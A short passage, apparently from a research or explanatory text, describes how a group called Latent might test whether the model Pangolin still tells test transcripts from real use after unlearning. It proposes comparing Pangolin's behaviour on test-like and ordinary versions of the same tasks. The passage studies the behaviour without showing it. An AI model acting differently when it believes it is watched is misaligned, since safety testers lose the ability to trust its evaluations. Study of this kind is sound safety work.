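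Evaluation awareness needs a different test, because it isn't a list of facts. Latent could measure how well Pangolin sorts transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, before and after unlearning. But successful unlearning wouldn't bring the score down to chance, because any capable model can pick up clues from the text, even if it has never read about testing. A safety tester mainly cares whether Pangolin behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. Latent could give it the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare its behaviour. If the behaviour is the same, Pangolin may be unable to tell the two forms apart, it may notice the difference and not act on it, or it may have recognised both as tests.
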